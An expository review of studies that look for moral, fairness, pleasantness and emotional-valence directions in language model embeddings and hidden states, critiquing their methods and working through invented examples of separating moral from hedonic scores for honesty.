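### A map of fair and unfair sentences

Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, looked for a moral dimension in sentence embeddings of 1,536 numbers each, produced by a model based on GPT-3.5. Fitz built a fairness axis by taking the difference between the embeddings in each of five pairs of short phrases and adding the differences, rather than by running PCA. The pairs contrast responsible with irresponsible behaviour, joyous with sad events, things that benefit society with things that don't, freedom and reward with prison and punishment,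 and benefit with harm.

Fitz next used topology, the study of how the parts of a shape connect. He projected several hundred sentences about fair and unfair acts onto the axis and divided the axis into overlapping intervals. Within each interval, a clustering method grouped the sentences by their full embeddings. Each group became a dot on a map, and a line joined two dots if their groups shared sentences. The map had two parts, one fair and one unfair, linked only through a cluster of morally ambiguous sentences.

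Fitz concludes that models of this kind develop a moral dimension during training, but the map is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The method never puts sentences from distant intervals in the same dot, so it stretches the map along whatever axis the researcher chooses, even sentence length. The gap in the middle may come from the choice of sentences, since people had judged half of them fair and half unfair. The method does not guarantee that the human labels will match the two ends of the map. Fitz shows this match with colours but gives no correlation or error rate.

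The axis also includes pleasure, because one of its five differences is joyous minus sad. A sentence can therefore score higher on fairness merely by being cheerful. Fitz does not report a version of the map without that term or a comparison with an axis for sentiment alone.

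## Pleasantness, pain and valence inside models

The moral directions in BERT may partly measure how pleasant an act sounds. Studies of pleasantness itself have a similar problem, because a direction that separates a good meal from a toothache may represent general valence rather than hedonic value. Some of the studies below use ratings or descriptions of what a person experiences, and others use the tone of emotions, films and reviews.

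### Ranking everyday events by pleasantness

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing what language models know about morality. Its "utilitarianism" part, named after the theory that only happiness matters in itself, contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Paid online workers wrote each pair and ranked the two scenarios by how pleasant they would be "for the person in the scenario", from the viewpoint of a typical American. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers discarded pairs with substantial disagreement. In one pair, someone eats either a sour apple or a sour Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. In another, someone learns they have cancer either on their birthday or at their wedding.

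This part of ETHICS measures hedonic value, despite its name. Nobody in the apple example does anything right or wrong, and a separate part of the dataset has labels for whether an act is wrong.

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether PCA would find pleasantness in models that had no training on these rankings. They embedded the scenarios with 14 models, all old by now, and ran PCA on the embeddings. To compare scenarios S and T, they computed

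difference = P(S) − P(T)

where P is a scenario's position on the first component. A simple classifier then learned from the human rankings which end of the component was the pleasant one. In a variant called paired mode, they subtracted the two embeddings first and ran PCA on the differences.

The first component of text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model, ordered 73.9% of new pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large reached 74.6% after training on all the labelled pairs. With 300 components instead of one, the best accuracy was 81.84%, so the first component leaves out much of the information about pleasantness.

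The 73.9% is the best result from 14 models, five prompts and two modes, so it is not typical, although luck is unlikely to have raised it much with almost 5,000 test pairs. An earlier version, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2023), reported a nearly identical best result of 73.7%, but in paired mode. Its best result in single mode was 68.4%, whereas the later 73.9% comes from single mode with no added prompt.

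### Why the dataset helps PCA

PCA did not use the human rankings, but Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset provides a kind of supervision because it was built to isolate one concept. The effect is easiest to see in paired mode, where PCA runs on the difference between two scenarios' embeddings. Suppose embeddings vary along two independent directions, topic with a variance of 9 and pleasantness with a variance of 4. PCA on single scenarios would return topic, which has the larger variance. But if the scenarios in each pair share a topic and vary independently in pleasantness, subtracting one from the other cancels the topic and leaves a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 for pleasantness, so PCA returns pleasantness.

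In single mode the topics do not cancel, so the 73.9% is more informative. But the scenarios are still short accounts of something nice or nasty happening to the narrator, and they probably vary more in pleasantness than ordinary text does, which would make pleasantness easier for PCA to find. The list of friendly and hostile verbs in the BERT study helped PCA in a similar way.

This may also explain why accuracy on the first component sometimes fell as models grew within the DeBERTa family, whereas accuracy with 300 components never fell with size in any family. A larger model may represent pleasantness just as well as a smaller one but represent some other difference between the scenarios more strongly, so that this difference becomes the first component. Accuracy on the first component therefore depends on how prominent pleasantness is in a model's embeddings, as well as on how much the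 model has learned about it.

The human rankings measure how pleasant something is for a person, but the component may still track general valence. "Tide pod" has worse associations than "apple", and Freire and colleagues did not compare the component with a sentiment score or with the moral labels elsewhere in ETHICS. Commenters on the 2023 version objected that simple pleasure is only a small part of what people value. That is a fair criticism of any broad claim about human values, but testing for a hedonic scale requires a narrow question about pleasantness.

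### A choice between points and pain

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for representations of pain and pleasure in a model's hidden states while it made a choice. They used Gemma-2-9B-it, a 2024 chat model from Google, and a game from an earlier study by Keeling and colleagues. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with instructions to maximise them. In some prompts, choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". In others, choosing 2 brings pleasure. The prompt gives the strength of the feeling as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. The study therefore concerns a feeling that the prompt assigns to whoever makes the choice, which is closer to hedonic value than to general valence.

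| Feeling in the prompt | Chose 3 | Chose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 0% | 99.2% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 0.8% | 97.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 99.3% | 0.3% |

The model gave up a point to avoid pain even at the lowest numbered level. It never chose 3 in the 50 trials at each of the ten levels. So its choice depended on whether the prompt mentioned pain, and hardly at all on how intense the pain was. Pleasure changed the choice only when the prompt gave the pleasure's strength as a number, which is hard to explain if the model simply weighs pleasantness against points.

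Bianco and Shiller then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random pleasure prompt scores higher than a random pain prompt (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probes reached 1.00 from the first or second layer onwards, while a control classifier trained on word counts alone reached 0.741. If the control is sound, the hidden states contain information beyond the prompts' vocabulary.

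The control appears not to have worked as intended, though. The pain prompts contain the word "pain" where the pleasure prompts contain "pleasure", so a classifier that counts words should also reach 1.00. The control's raw AUC was 0.259, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the researchers reversed its direction to get 0.741.

The probes also had an easy task. There were only 36 different prompts (ten numbers and eight verbal labels, each used for both pain and pleasure), and the researchers scored the probes on the same prompts they had used for training. Because each hidden state has thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate 36 points perfectly even if the labels are arbitrary, and one layer of attention is enough to copy information about the word "pain" to the last token. The perfect separation is therefore no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. Bianco and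 Shiller also describe it as compatible with regularities in the wording.

The results for intensity have the same weakness. When prompts gave intensity as a number, the best probes at the last token explained 80% of the variance for pain and 83% for pleasure. When prompts used verbal labels, the rank correlations reached 0.74 for pain and 0.86 for pleasure. But a probe that recovers a 7 from a prompt containing "7" may only be detecting the digit. Bianco and Shiller suggest a more informative test for future work, which would train the probe on the numbered prompts and check whether it places "excruciating" near 10.

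### Pushing the choice

To test whether the model uses this information, they subtracted the average hidden state for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts. They added this direction to the hidden state at layer 15 and measured the margin m, the model's raw score for "2" minus its score for "3". The margin gives the probability of choosing 2 when only these two options count:

P(2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

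Without intervention, the margin was 1.25, so P(2) was 78%. The largest push towards pleasure raised P(2) to 90%, and the largest push towards pain lowered it to 42%. Small pushes had almost no effect, and at layer 13 large pushes had the opposite effect. Removing the direction at layer 15 reduced P(2) only from 78% to 75%, and replacing the whole hidden state with the average for pain or pleasure prompts did not change P(2).

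It is also puzzling that a push towards pain favoured 3, because pain for choosing 3 is a reason to choose 2. The pleasure prompts attach the feeling to 2 and the pain prompts attach it to 3, so the direction between them probably also contains a difference between "2" and "3". A simpler explanation is therefore that adding this direction could raise the score for "2" without any role for pleasure.

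The study also doesn't report the effect of an equally large push in a random direction, and it covers only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. The results show that this direction can affect the choice, but they give little reason to call it a hedonic scale. Swapping the options in some trials, so that pain goes with 2 and pleasure with 3, would separate the effect of pain and pleasure from the effect of the digits.

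### Emotion vectors in a deployed model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, controlled better for vocabulary in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as happy, calm and desperate. For each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies, to reduce the influence of unrelated attributes.

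PCA on the 171 emotion vectors gave a first component that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism and accounts for 26% of the variance. For the 45 emotions shared with an earlier human study, it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasure. The second component accounted for 15% of the variance and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is. The first component is a general valence scale for emotions, which makes it closer to hedonic value than a scale for reviews would be, but the 171 emotions include some with a moral side, such as guilt and hostility.

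In one test of whether vocabulary explains the hidden states, a user writes that they feel great and their pain is gone after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. The early layers show no clear difference, but in the later layers the hidden states point further along the "terrified" vector for the dangerous dose. The tone of the individual words cannot explain this, since only a digit changes. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a study of the components that produce emotional text, uses input texts without emotion words, so such words cannot explain why the hidden states differ when the model expresses different emotions.

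To represent hedonic value, a model must also track whose experience it is. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions. When the text referred again to one of the two people, the vector for that person's emotion became more active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This pattern would not appear if the model represented only a single emotional tone for the whole passage.

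The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They had the model choose between the two activities in every possible pair from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. Activities tended to score higher if they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower if they activated "hostile" (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into a 77% preference. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with that vector's original correlation with the scores, so a general disturbance of the model is unlikely to explain the changes.

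This supports the claim that a model uses something like valence much better than the points game does. But it does not isolate pleasantness, because the activities also differ morally. One of the most preferred activities, "be trusted with something important to someone", scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people was very unpopular and scored 583. Steering with "hostile" could lower a score by making an activity seem wrong, unpleasant or both. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not imply that the model has any subjective experience.

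### One recipe in fourteen models

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, applied a similar but smaller-scale method to many models. They wrote nine short stories, one each for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness and a neutral state, and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times. They averaged the hidden states for each emotion at the second-to-last layer and took the first principal component of the nine averages, which explained 41 to 58% of their variance. The choice of emotions again makes it much easier for PCA to find a valence axis, since four are negative, four are positive and one is neutral.

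This axis is a scale of general valence. In the anger story, a driver cuts someone off and laughs, which is both unpleasant for the victim and wrong of the driver. To compare the axis with human judgments, Radwan and colleagues used 28 emotional video clips that 123 viewers had rated for valence. They projected a written description of each clip onto the axis and correlated the positions with the average ratings.

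| Models | Correlation with viewers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Mistral-7B | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Gemma-27B, Gemma-4-31B, Phi-2 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Pythia-1.4B, TinyLlama-1.1B, BLOOM-560M | 0.03 to 0.28 |

The best seven models are all well above 0.85, and size does not explain their lead, since the smallest Qwen3 model does about as well as the largest. But six of the seven come from one family, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a universal axis than agreement among seven unrelated models would be. The three older, small models show almost no sign of the axis.

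The axis also predicts whether film reviews are positive, with an AUC of 0.832 for Qwen3-4B. The paper compares this with 0.837 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples, but its appendix gives 0.951 for such a classifier on the same hidden states. By the appendix's figures, a classifier trained on fewer than 100 labelled examples would match the axis. The result is still impressive for an axis derived from nine stories. However, a bad review is about the quality of a film and gives little information about how pleasant an event is for the person in it.

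It is less clear how specific the axis is. Radwan and colleagues used the same method to build axes for 20 other concepts, including politeness, urgency and sarcasm. The axes separated the two poles of their own concepts with an average AUC of 0.97, and the poles of other concepts with an average of 0.83. The researchers treat this gap as evidence that the axes are concept-specific. But 0.83 is high for supposedly unrelated concepts, even though choosing the better orientation of the axis each time raised the score a little. A shared component of general goodness or intensity could explain the overlap.

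### What the brain recordings add

Scalp electrodes recorded the viewers' brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) while they watched the clips. Radwan and colleagues averaged the recordings across viewers and trained a linear model to predict each clip's position on the Qwen3-4B axis, testing it each time on a clip left out of training. The predictions correlated at 0.80 with the true positions. The correlation was 0.87 for an axis from the text half of CLIP, a model that matches text and images, and 0.07 for a random direction.

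The same recordings predicted the viewers' own valence ratings at 0.86. Since the axis already agrees closely with those ratings, the EEG result adds little evidence about the models. The result also depends on few clips, because at the best combination of electrode and frequency band, the correlation with the axis was 0.87 for the nine clips showing anger, amusement or tenderness and −0.02 for the other 19. The signal was strongest at the back of the head, over visual areas, so it may partly reflect what the angry and tender clips look like. The EEG result is therefore not good evidence that brains and language models share one scale of pleasantness.

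### Removing the axis

Valence is not confined to the axis. Radwan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the full hidden states of Qwen3-4B, and it reached an AUC of 0.909. They then removed the axis and trained a new classifier on what was left, which reached 0.907. The drop was larger than for random directions, so the axis does contain some information about sentiment, but nearly all of that information was also available elsewhere in the hidden states.

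Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, used the same nine emotions in August and found much larger effects. Removing the axis at every layer and token lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell to about chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

The two results are compatible because the tests differ. In August, Radwan kept the classifier trained on the unaltered model, so it could not learn to use other directions after the removal. Its accuracy could therefore fall even if those directions still carried the same information. The August test also removed the axis throughout the model, which may have destroyed some information that the June test left in place. Both tests used a separate classifier to judge the reviews, so neither shows how much the model's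 own answers depend on the axis.

Steering comes closer to testing that. Radwan added the axis to hidden states while the models wrote text, and measured the rank correlation between steering strength and how positive the text was. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.45 in four Llama and Mistral models, but its absolute value was below 0.05 in the Qwen and Gemma models. Qwen3 models had matched the viewers' valence ratings about as closely as any in the June study, so a good match with human ratings does not guarantee that steering along the axis will change how positive a model's text is.

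## Moral and hedonic value in one embedding

In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff (2023) directly tested whether an embedding distinguishes moral from hedonic value, which neither Fitz's fairness axis nor the pleasantness component that Freire and colleagues found could show. They looked for a moral scale and a hedonic scale in the same embedding, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They presented the work at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. *Value Entanglement*, which Leshinskaya co-wrote, cites it as *Value as semantics*.

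### Value as semantics

Many AI agents represent value as a single number. A chess program scores each position by how promising it is and picks the move that leads to the highest score. This works because chess has clear rules and one goal. But an agent that manages someone's correspondence faces decisions nobody listed in advance, such as whether to mention an error a client has overlooked.

Leshinskaya and Chakroff propose taking the value of a state or action from a language embedding. They call this "value-as-semantics" because it treats value as part of meaning, much as size is part of the meaning of "elephant". A text's value is the projection of its embedding onto a direction from bad to good, with separate directions for moral and hedonic value. Any sentence can be given a value this way, including one that no person has rated. An agent could describe the likely result of each option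 in a sentence, embed the sentences and compare their values.

The proposal works only if value is separable from other attributes of meaning. An agent that has to weigh what is right against what is pleasant also needs moral value to be separable from hedonic value.

### The lottery and the wallet

The first condition held, since both scales were separable from a control attribute unrelated to value. The second condition did not hold, and Leshinskaya and Chakroff describe moral and hedonic value as "deeply entangled". For example, "winning the lottery" got a high moral value, and "losing my wallet" got a low one.

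People probably consider both events morally neutral, since neither involves doing anything right or wrong. When *Value Entanglement* collected human ratings from −10 (very wrong) to 10 (very virtuous), taking the elevator instead of the stairs got 1.10, and buying a new phone while the old one still worked got 0.39. A lottery win would probably not get a much higher rating.

The control attribute rules out the explanation that any two scales in this embedding would look alike. The moral and hedonic scales could still both mostly measure general valence, since a control with no good or bad end would also differ from a valence scale.

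The abstract gives no correlations, word lists or human ratings, so it doesn't show how strong the entanglement was, and its two examples may be among the worst cases. *Value Entanglement* reports that honest acts scored high on the 2023 study's moral axis. A moral scale should produce that result, but a scale of general approval would too.

The amount of overlap can change which action an agent judges to be more moral. Suppose confessing a mistake has a moral value of 3 and a hedonic value of −5 for the person who confesses, while hiding it has a moral value of −3 and a hedonic value of 2. If the moral score includes half of the hedonic value, confessing scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and hiding scores −3 + 1 = −2, so confessing still correctly ranks higher. If it includes all of the hedonic value, confessing scores −2 and hiding scores −1, so hiding wrongly ranks higher.

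Leshinskaya and Chakroff conclude that developers must solve this problem before language models can make reasonable moral judgments. This goes too far if it includes judgments a model gives in words. In *Value Entanglement*, GPT-3.5's morality ratings of 68 sentences correlated at .97 with human ratings, although the sentences were not designed to separate morality from pleasantness. The conclusion is more convincing for an agent that reads its values directly from an embedding.

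### Two explanations within the model

One possible cause of the overlap is that moral and hedonic value share words such as "good" and "terrible". A network trained to predict text tends to give similar representations to inputs with similar continuations. "She did a good thing" and "she had a good day" can both lead to congratulations, so the network may represent them similarly. *Value Entanglement* describes this as a likely cause of overlap between kinds of value, and suggests that later training adds to it by rewarding different kinds of good answers in the same way. The paper does not test either suggestion directly. Models can use context to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, so sharing a word does not make overlap inevitable.

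The overlap could instead come from the words that define the axes. Suppose an embedding stores moral value, hedonic value and general tone along three directions m, h and t, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. "Kind" is a nicer word than "cruel" as well as a morally better one, so the difference between them might be m + t. The difference between "delightful" and "painful" might be h + t. The cosine between the two axes is then

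(m + t) · (h + t) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

If tone contributes twice as much as the specific kind of value, the axes are m + 2t and h + 2t, and the cosine rises to 4/5.

In the first case, a lottery win with the embedding h + t has no moral content, but it projects to 1/√2 (about 0.71) on the supposedly moral axis. A lost wallet with the embedding −h − t projects to about −0.71. The axes would therefore reproduce both of the reported errors even though the embedding stores moral and hedonic value separately. Averaging more word pairs would not help, because averaging removes what is specific to each pair and keeps what the pairs share, including tone.

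The 2026 follow-up used explicit terms such as "unethical" and "ungrammatical", but its moral and grammatical axes still overlapped strongly in an OpenAI embedding model. This is some evidence that more precise words are not enough to separate the axes, though they might help.

If the axis words are the problem, a probe trained on examples such as painful rescues and enjoyable thefts should be able to recover moral value without pleasantness, and an agent could use the probe's direction instead. If the embedding itself barely distinguishes the two, no direction will separate them well. The lottery and wallet examples fit either explanation.

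### Whether people judge the wicked less happy

A third possibility is that the model has learned a connection that people themselves make, as Kozlowski and colleagues suggest for the overlap between word scales.

Philosophers have argued about this connection since antiquity. Aristotle held that happiness consists in living virtuously, while most psychologists define it as frequent pleasant feelings, few unpleasant ones and satisfaction with one's life. In *The Good in Happiness*, Phillips, Nyholm and Liao (2014) asked which view is closer to how people ordinarily use the word.

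In their first experiment, 182 students read about a doctor named Richard, who sometimes enjoys his work, is upset by it equally often, and feels fulfilled when he thinks about it. For some students he worked in a Red Cross field hospital, and for others in a Nazi death camp. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with "Richard is happy" was 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the Nazi doctor. But the description of Richard's mind was short, so the students may simply have imagined different feelings for the two men.

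Phillips and colleagues therefore gave 71 other students one story about a gay man from a religious family who is dating someone he likes and occasionally feels guilty. Students who considered his lifestyle more immoral rated him as less happy (r = −.417). Their moral views did not correlate significantly with how much distress they thought he felt (r = .173). The sample is too small to treat that correlation as zero, but controlling for distress only weakened the correlation between immorality and happiness from −.417 to −.344.

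A third experiment, first published in 2011, compared "happy" with "unhappy". Participants read about a woman named Maria, who was either working hard for her family or doing whatever it took to climb the social ladder in Los Angeles. Her way of life affected whether participants called her happy but not whether they called her unhappy. If they had imagined that the social climber felt worse, both answers should have changed. However, the "happy" question always followed a description of pleasant feelings and the "unhappy" question a description of unpleasant ones. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and conclude that, in ordinary use, being happy means feeling good when one ought to.

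### A minority behind the average

In the draft paper *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (2023), Kneer and Haybron dispute this conclusion. They reanalysed data from *True happiness* (2017), a later study led by Phillips. In one of its stories, a nurse feels good almost every day, either because she gives sick children vitamins or because she poisons them. The analysis included only participants who accepted that the character felt good and was satisfied with life. Among those who read both versions of a story, the average happiness rating was 6.48 for good characters and 5.63 for bad ones.

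Participants still rated the bad characters well above the midpoint of 4, and 67% gave both versions the same rating, so the difference in the averages came from the remaining third. Some of them explained that the bad character must be mentally ill or secretly miserable, which is a belief about the character's feelings rather than a moral condition on happiness. About 80% of participants gave identical ratings for the nurse, but only 50% did for a man who sexually abuses his niece, the story that prompted the most doubts about the character's feelings.

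Kneer and Haybron then wrote stories in which the wrongdoer's own society approves of the wrong, so that readers have less reason to imagine guilt or isolation. One compares a cheerful slaveholder with a cheerful doctor, and another compares a warrior who tortures captives with a merciful trader. Of 164 participants, about four in five rated the two characters in their story as equally happy. Happiness ratings differed on average by about a third of a standard deviation (d = .35), compared with 1.85 for ratings of moral character.

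This experiment may understate the effect. The immoral characters averaged close to 6 out of 7 for happiness, which left little room for higher ratings, and participants saw both characters on one screen, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. But when asked directly, about four in five said that by "happy" they mean only a positive state of mind.

The exact wording of the question also matters. In similar experiments, *The folk concept of the good life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) found that for a large majority, bad character strongly lowered ratings of whether someone has a good life but had no effect on ratings of happiness or well-being. A hedonic axis built from phrases like "a good life" would probably already contain moral value.

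So morality somewhat affects people's judgments of happiness, but probably not for most people once they accept that the wrongdoer feels fine. An embedding could still pick up the association from the minority, or from stories in which villains end badly. But these experiments test whether morality affects judgments of happiness, while in the lottery and wallet errors good or bad fortune affects the assigned moral value, and the experiments give no reason to think that people consider a lottery winner virtuous.

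### What a fair human baseline needs

The human baseline has to come from the same sentences as the model's scores, because the correlation between moral and hedonic value depends heavily on which sentences are included. It would be high if the sentences described only hugs and murders, but could be close to zero if they described equal numbers of painful rescues, pleasant favours, enjoyable thefts and miserable crimes.

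Separate groups of people should rate morality and pleasantness, because someone who answers both questions may let one answer influence the other or deliberately keep them apart. *Value Entanglement* used separate groups for morality and grammar, with an average of 41 raters per sentence, and the two sets of ratings correlated at .05. That correlation cannot serve as a baseline for morality and pleasantness, because the sentences were written to make morality and grammar independent. The hedonic question should be about pleasantness at the time and avoid the terms "happy" and "good life".

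Noise in the model's scales also affects the comparison. Suppose human moral and hedonic ratings correlate at .3, and the model's two scales correlate with the matching human ratings at .8 and .7. If the errors in the two scales are unrelated to each other and to the ratings, the model's scales should correlate at

.8 × .7 × .3 ≈ .17

A correlation of .6 between the model's scales would then be far higher than human overlap can explain. Even a correlation of .3, which equals the human figure, would be higher than expected.

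Even a clear excess would not show which scale is inaccurate, because a correlation is the same in both directions. A more direct test for the lottery and wallet errors would use only sentences that people rate as morally neutral and check whether the model's moral scores rise with human ratings of pleasantness.

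## Placing honesty on a moral scale and a hedonic scale

Honesty is a good concept to place on both scales because most people admire it and many find it unpleasant to practise. Its position depends on the researcher's choices, such as how to word the concept, how to build the two axes and whether to correct for the overlap between them.

### How people rate honesty

The best-known English ratings of honesty words measure likability, which is not exactly moral or hedonic value. In 1968, the psychologist Norman Anderson asked students how much they would like a person with each of 555 traits, on a scale from 0 to 6. *555 Anderson personality trait words* (Wright, 1998) reproduces the averages. "Honest" came second at 5.55, just behind "sincere", and "liar" came last at 0.26.

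| Trait | Likeableness | Opposite | Likeableness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 5.55 | dishonest | 0.41 | 5.14 |
| pleasant | 4.95 | unpleasant | 1.04 | 3.91 |
| happy | 5.14 | unhappy | 2.03 | 3.11 |
| lucky | 3.58 | unlucky | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Honesty affects how likeable a person is more than happiness does, and luck affects it very little. A scale based on these ratings would therefore not place a lottery winner near an honest person. But likeableness is not the same as morality, since "witty" (4.80) was rated more likeable than "moral" (4.11). Anderson's exact figures are also dated, because Chandler (2018), in *Likeableness and meaningfulness ratings of 555 (+487) person-descriptive words*, collected new ratings that correlated highly with his but differed significantly for a large share of the words.

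Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, separated morality from warmth. People rated how useful each of 170 traits would be for judging someone's moral character and for judging their warmth. Goodwin (2015) gives averages for groups of eight traits, on a scale from 1 to 9. The group that included honest, fair and loyal averaged 7.64 for morality and 5.50 for warmth, while the group that included kind, helpful and forgiving averaged 7.30 and 7.47. Honesty seems to be a more purely moral trait than kindness. A kind–cruel scale like the one Kozlowski and colleagues tested could therefore place honesty too low, because honest people need not be warm. However, these ratings measure usefulness, and "dishonest" might be just as useful as "honest" for judging character.

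Hedonic ratings are harder to find. The valence ratings in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) measure how a word makes the reader feel, and someone can feel good reading "honesty" but still dread telling a friend the truth. The newer *NRC Words of Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* is more useful for checking the moral scale. It rates more than 31,000 English terms for trust, which includes honesty, and separately for sociability, so a researcher could test whether a supposedly moral scale follows trust more closely than sociability.

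### Choosing the words and building the axes

The simplest choice is to embed the word "honesty", but its vector also encodes that it is an abstract noun about truth and lies, which is equally true of "dishonesty". "Being honest" is closer to an act, but English speakers often use "to be honest" to introduce criticism, so "being honest" may carry some of that critical tone. Near-synonyms would also give different results. In Anderson's ratings, "frank" scored 4.50, "candid" 3.89 and "blunt" 2.87, although all three describe people who say what they think. The students also disagreed more about "blunt" (variance 1.63) than about "honest" (0.47).

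A third option is to describe an honest act without naming the virtue, as in "I told the cashier she had given me ten dollars too much." This avoids the praise built into the word "honest", but it adds details such as the shop, the cashier and the small sum of money. Averaging over many honest acts in different settings reduces the influence of these details. Comparing each act with a dishonest version, such as keeping the ten dollars, also measures the difference that honesty makes in the same setting.

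The axes should come from the same kind of text as the item. A first-person sentence differs from a list of antonyms in many ways unrelated to value. *Value Entanglement* built its moral axis from sentences, by subtracting the average hidden state for 48 bad acts from the average for 48 good ones. The same method could produce a hedonic axis from morally neutral sentences about warm baths and toothaches.

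The comparison would be fairer if the good acts were no more pleasant on average than the bad ones, and if none of the sentences used to build the moral axis were about honesty. If "I confessed to my boss" is among the good acts, honesty will get a high moral score partly because the researcher labelled an honest act as good.

### An invented example

Suppose the moral and hedonic axes each have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. The researcher measures every position from the same neutral sentence, such as one about taking the elevator instead of the stairs. Honesty projects at 0.50 on the moral axis and 0.20 on the hedonic axis, and a lottery win projects at 0.35 and 0.60. All projections in this example and the two tables below are invented.

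On the moral axis, the lottery win gets 70% of honesty's score, which resembles the error that Leshinskaya and Chakroff reported. Subtracting the part of the moral axis that overlaps with the hedonic axis gives a corrected score:

corrected moral = (moral − 0.6 × hedonic) / 0.8

The 0.6 is the cosine between the axes. The subtraction leaves an axis of length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so dividing by 0.8 restores its length to 1. Honesty then scores (0.50 − 0.12) / 0.8 = 0.475, and the lottery win scores (0.35 − 0.36) / 0.8 ≈ −0.01. The correction hardly changes honesty's score but reduces the lottery win's to almost zero. Unlike whitening, it replaces one axis and leaves the rest of the space unchanged.

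A score of 0.475 means little by itself, so the next step is to compare it with anchor items, whose human ratings are already known. In *Value Entanglement*, people rated the elevator sentence at 1.10 and donating a kidney to a stranger at 9.05, on a scale from −10 to 10. If the kidney donation has a corrected score of 0.95 and the elevator sentence has 0, honesty is halfway between them. This corresponds to a human rating of

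1.10 + 0.5 × (9.05 − 1.10) ≈ 5.1

The researcher can then ask people to rate the same honest acts and see whether their average rating is close to 5.1. More anchors, including some bad acts, would help the researcher check whether a straight line is the right way to convert projections into ratings.

The rescaling has to come after the correction, because the formula assumes that both projections use the same units. If the researcher first doubled all the hedonic scores to fit another set of anchors, the moral score for honesty would fall to 0.325 and the score for the lottery win to about −0.46, which would wrongly mark winning as immoral.

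### What the correction can wrongly remove

The formula treats everything the two axes share as error. But much of morality concerns other people's pleasure and pain, so some of the overlap may belong in a moral scale.

| Item | Moral | Hedonic | Corrected moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| Comforting a frightened child | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.175 |
| Evading tax | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.575 |
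| Torturing a prisoner | −0.80 | −0.90 | −0.325 |

Comforting the child scores the same as honesty before the correction but far below it afterwards, because the child's relief counts against the act. Torture ends up rated less wrong than tax evasion because the prisoner's pain counts in its favour. The correction that fixes the lottery error therefore also lowers the scores of kind acts and raises those of cruel ones, so it suits honesty better than acts meant to cause or relieve suffering.

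The result also depends on which axis the researcher corrects. Removing the moral part from the hedonic axis gives honesty a hedonic score of (0.20 − 0.30) / 0.8 = −0.125, so honesty changes from mildly pleasant to mildly unpleasant. Correcting both axes is worse, because the two new axes would have a cosine of −0.6, and the arithmetic alone would make morally good things tend to look unpleasant.

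A smaller correction would subtract only enough of the hedonic score to make the model's correlation match the one in human ratings. This would preserve the connection people make between kindness and pleasure, but it requires many more human ratings than the simple formula does.

### Truths that hurt and lies that help

Even an accurate score for "honesty" would not determine the value of a particular truth or lie. The hedonic scores here describe how the patient, the mother and the seller feel.

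| Sentence | Moral | Hedonic | Corrected moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor tells a patient that the cancer has spread | 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.76 |
| A son tells his dying mother that her dead garden is in bloom | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| A seller hides a car's faulty brakes and gets the full price | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.73 |

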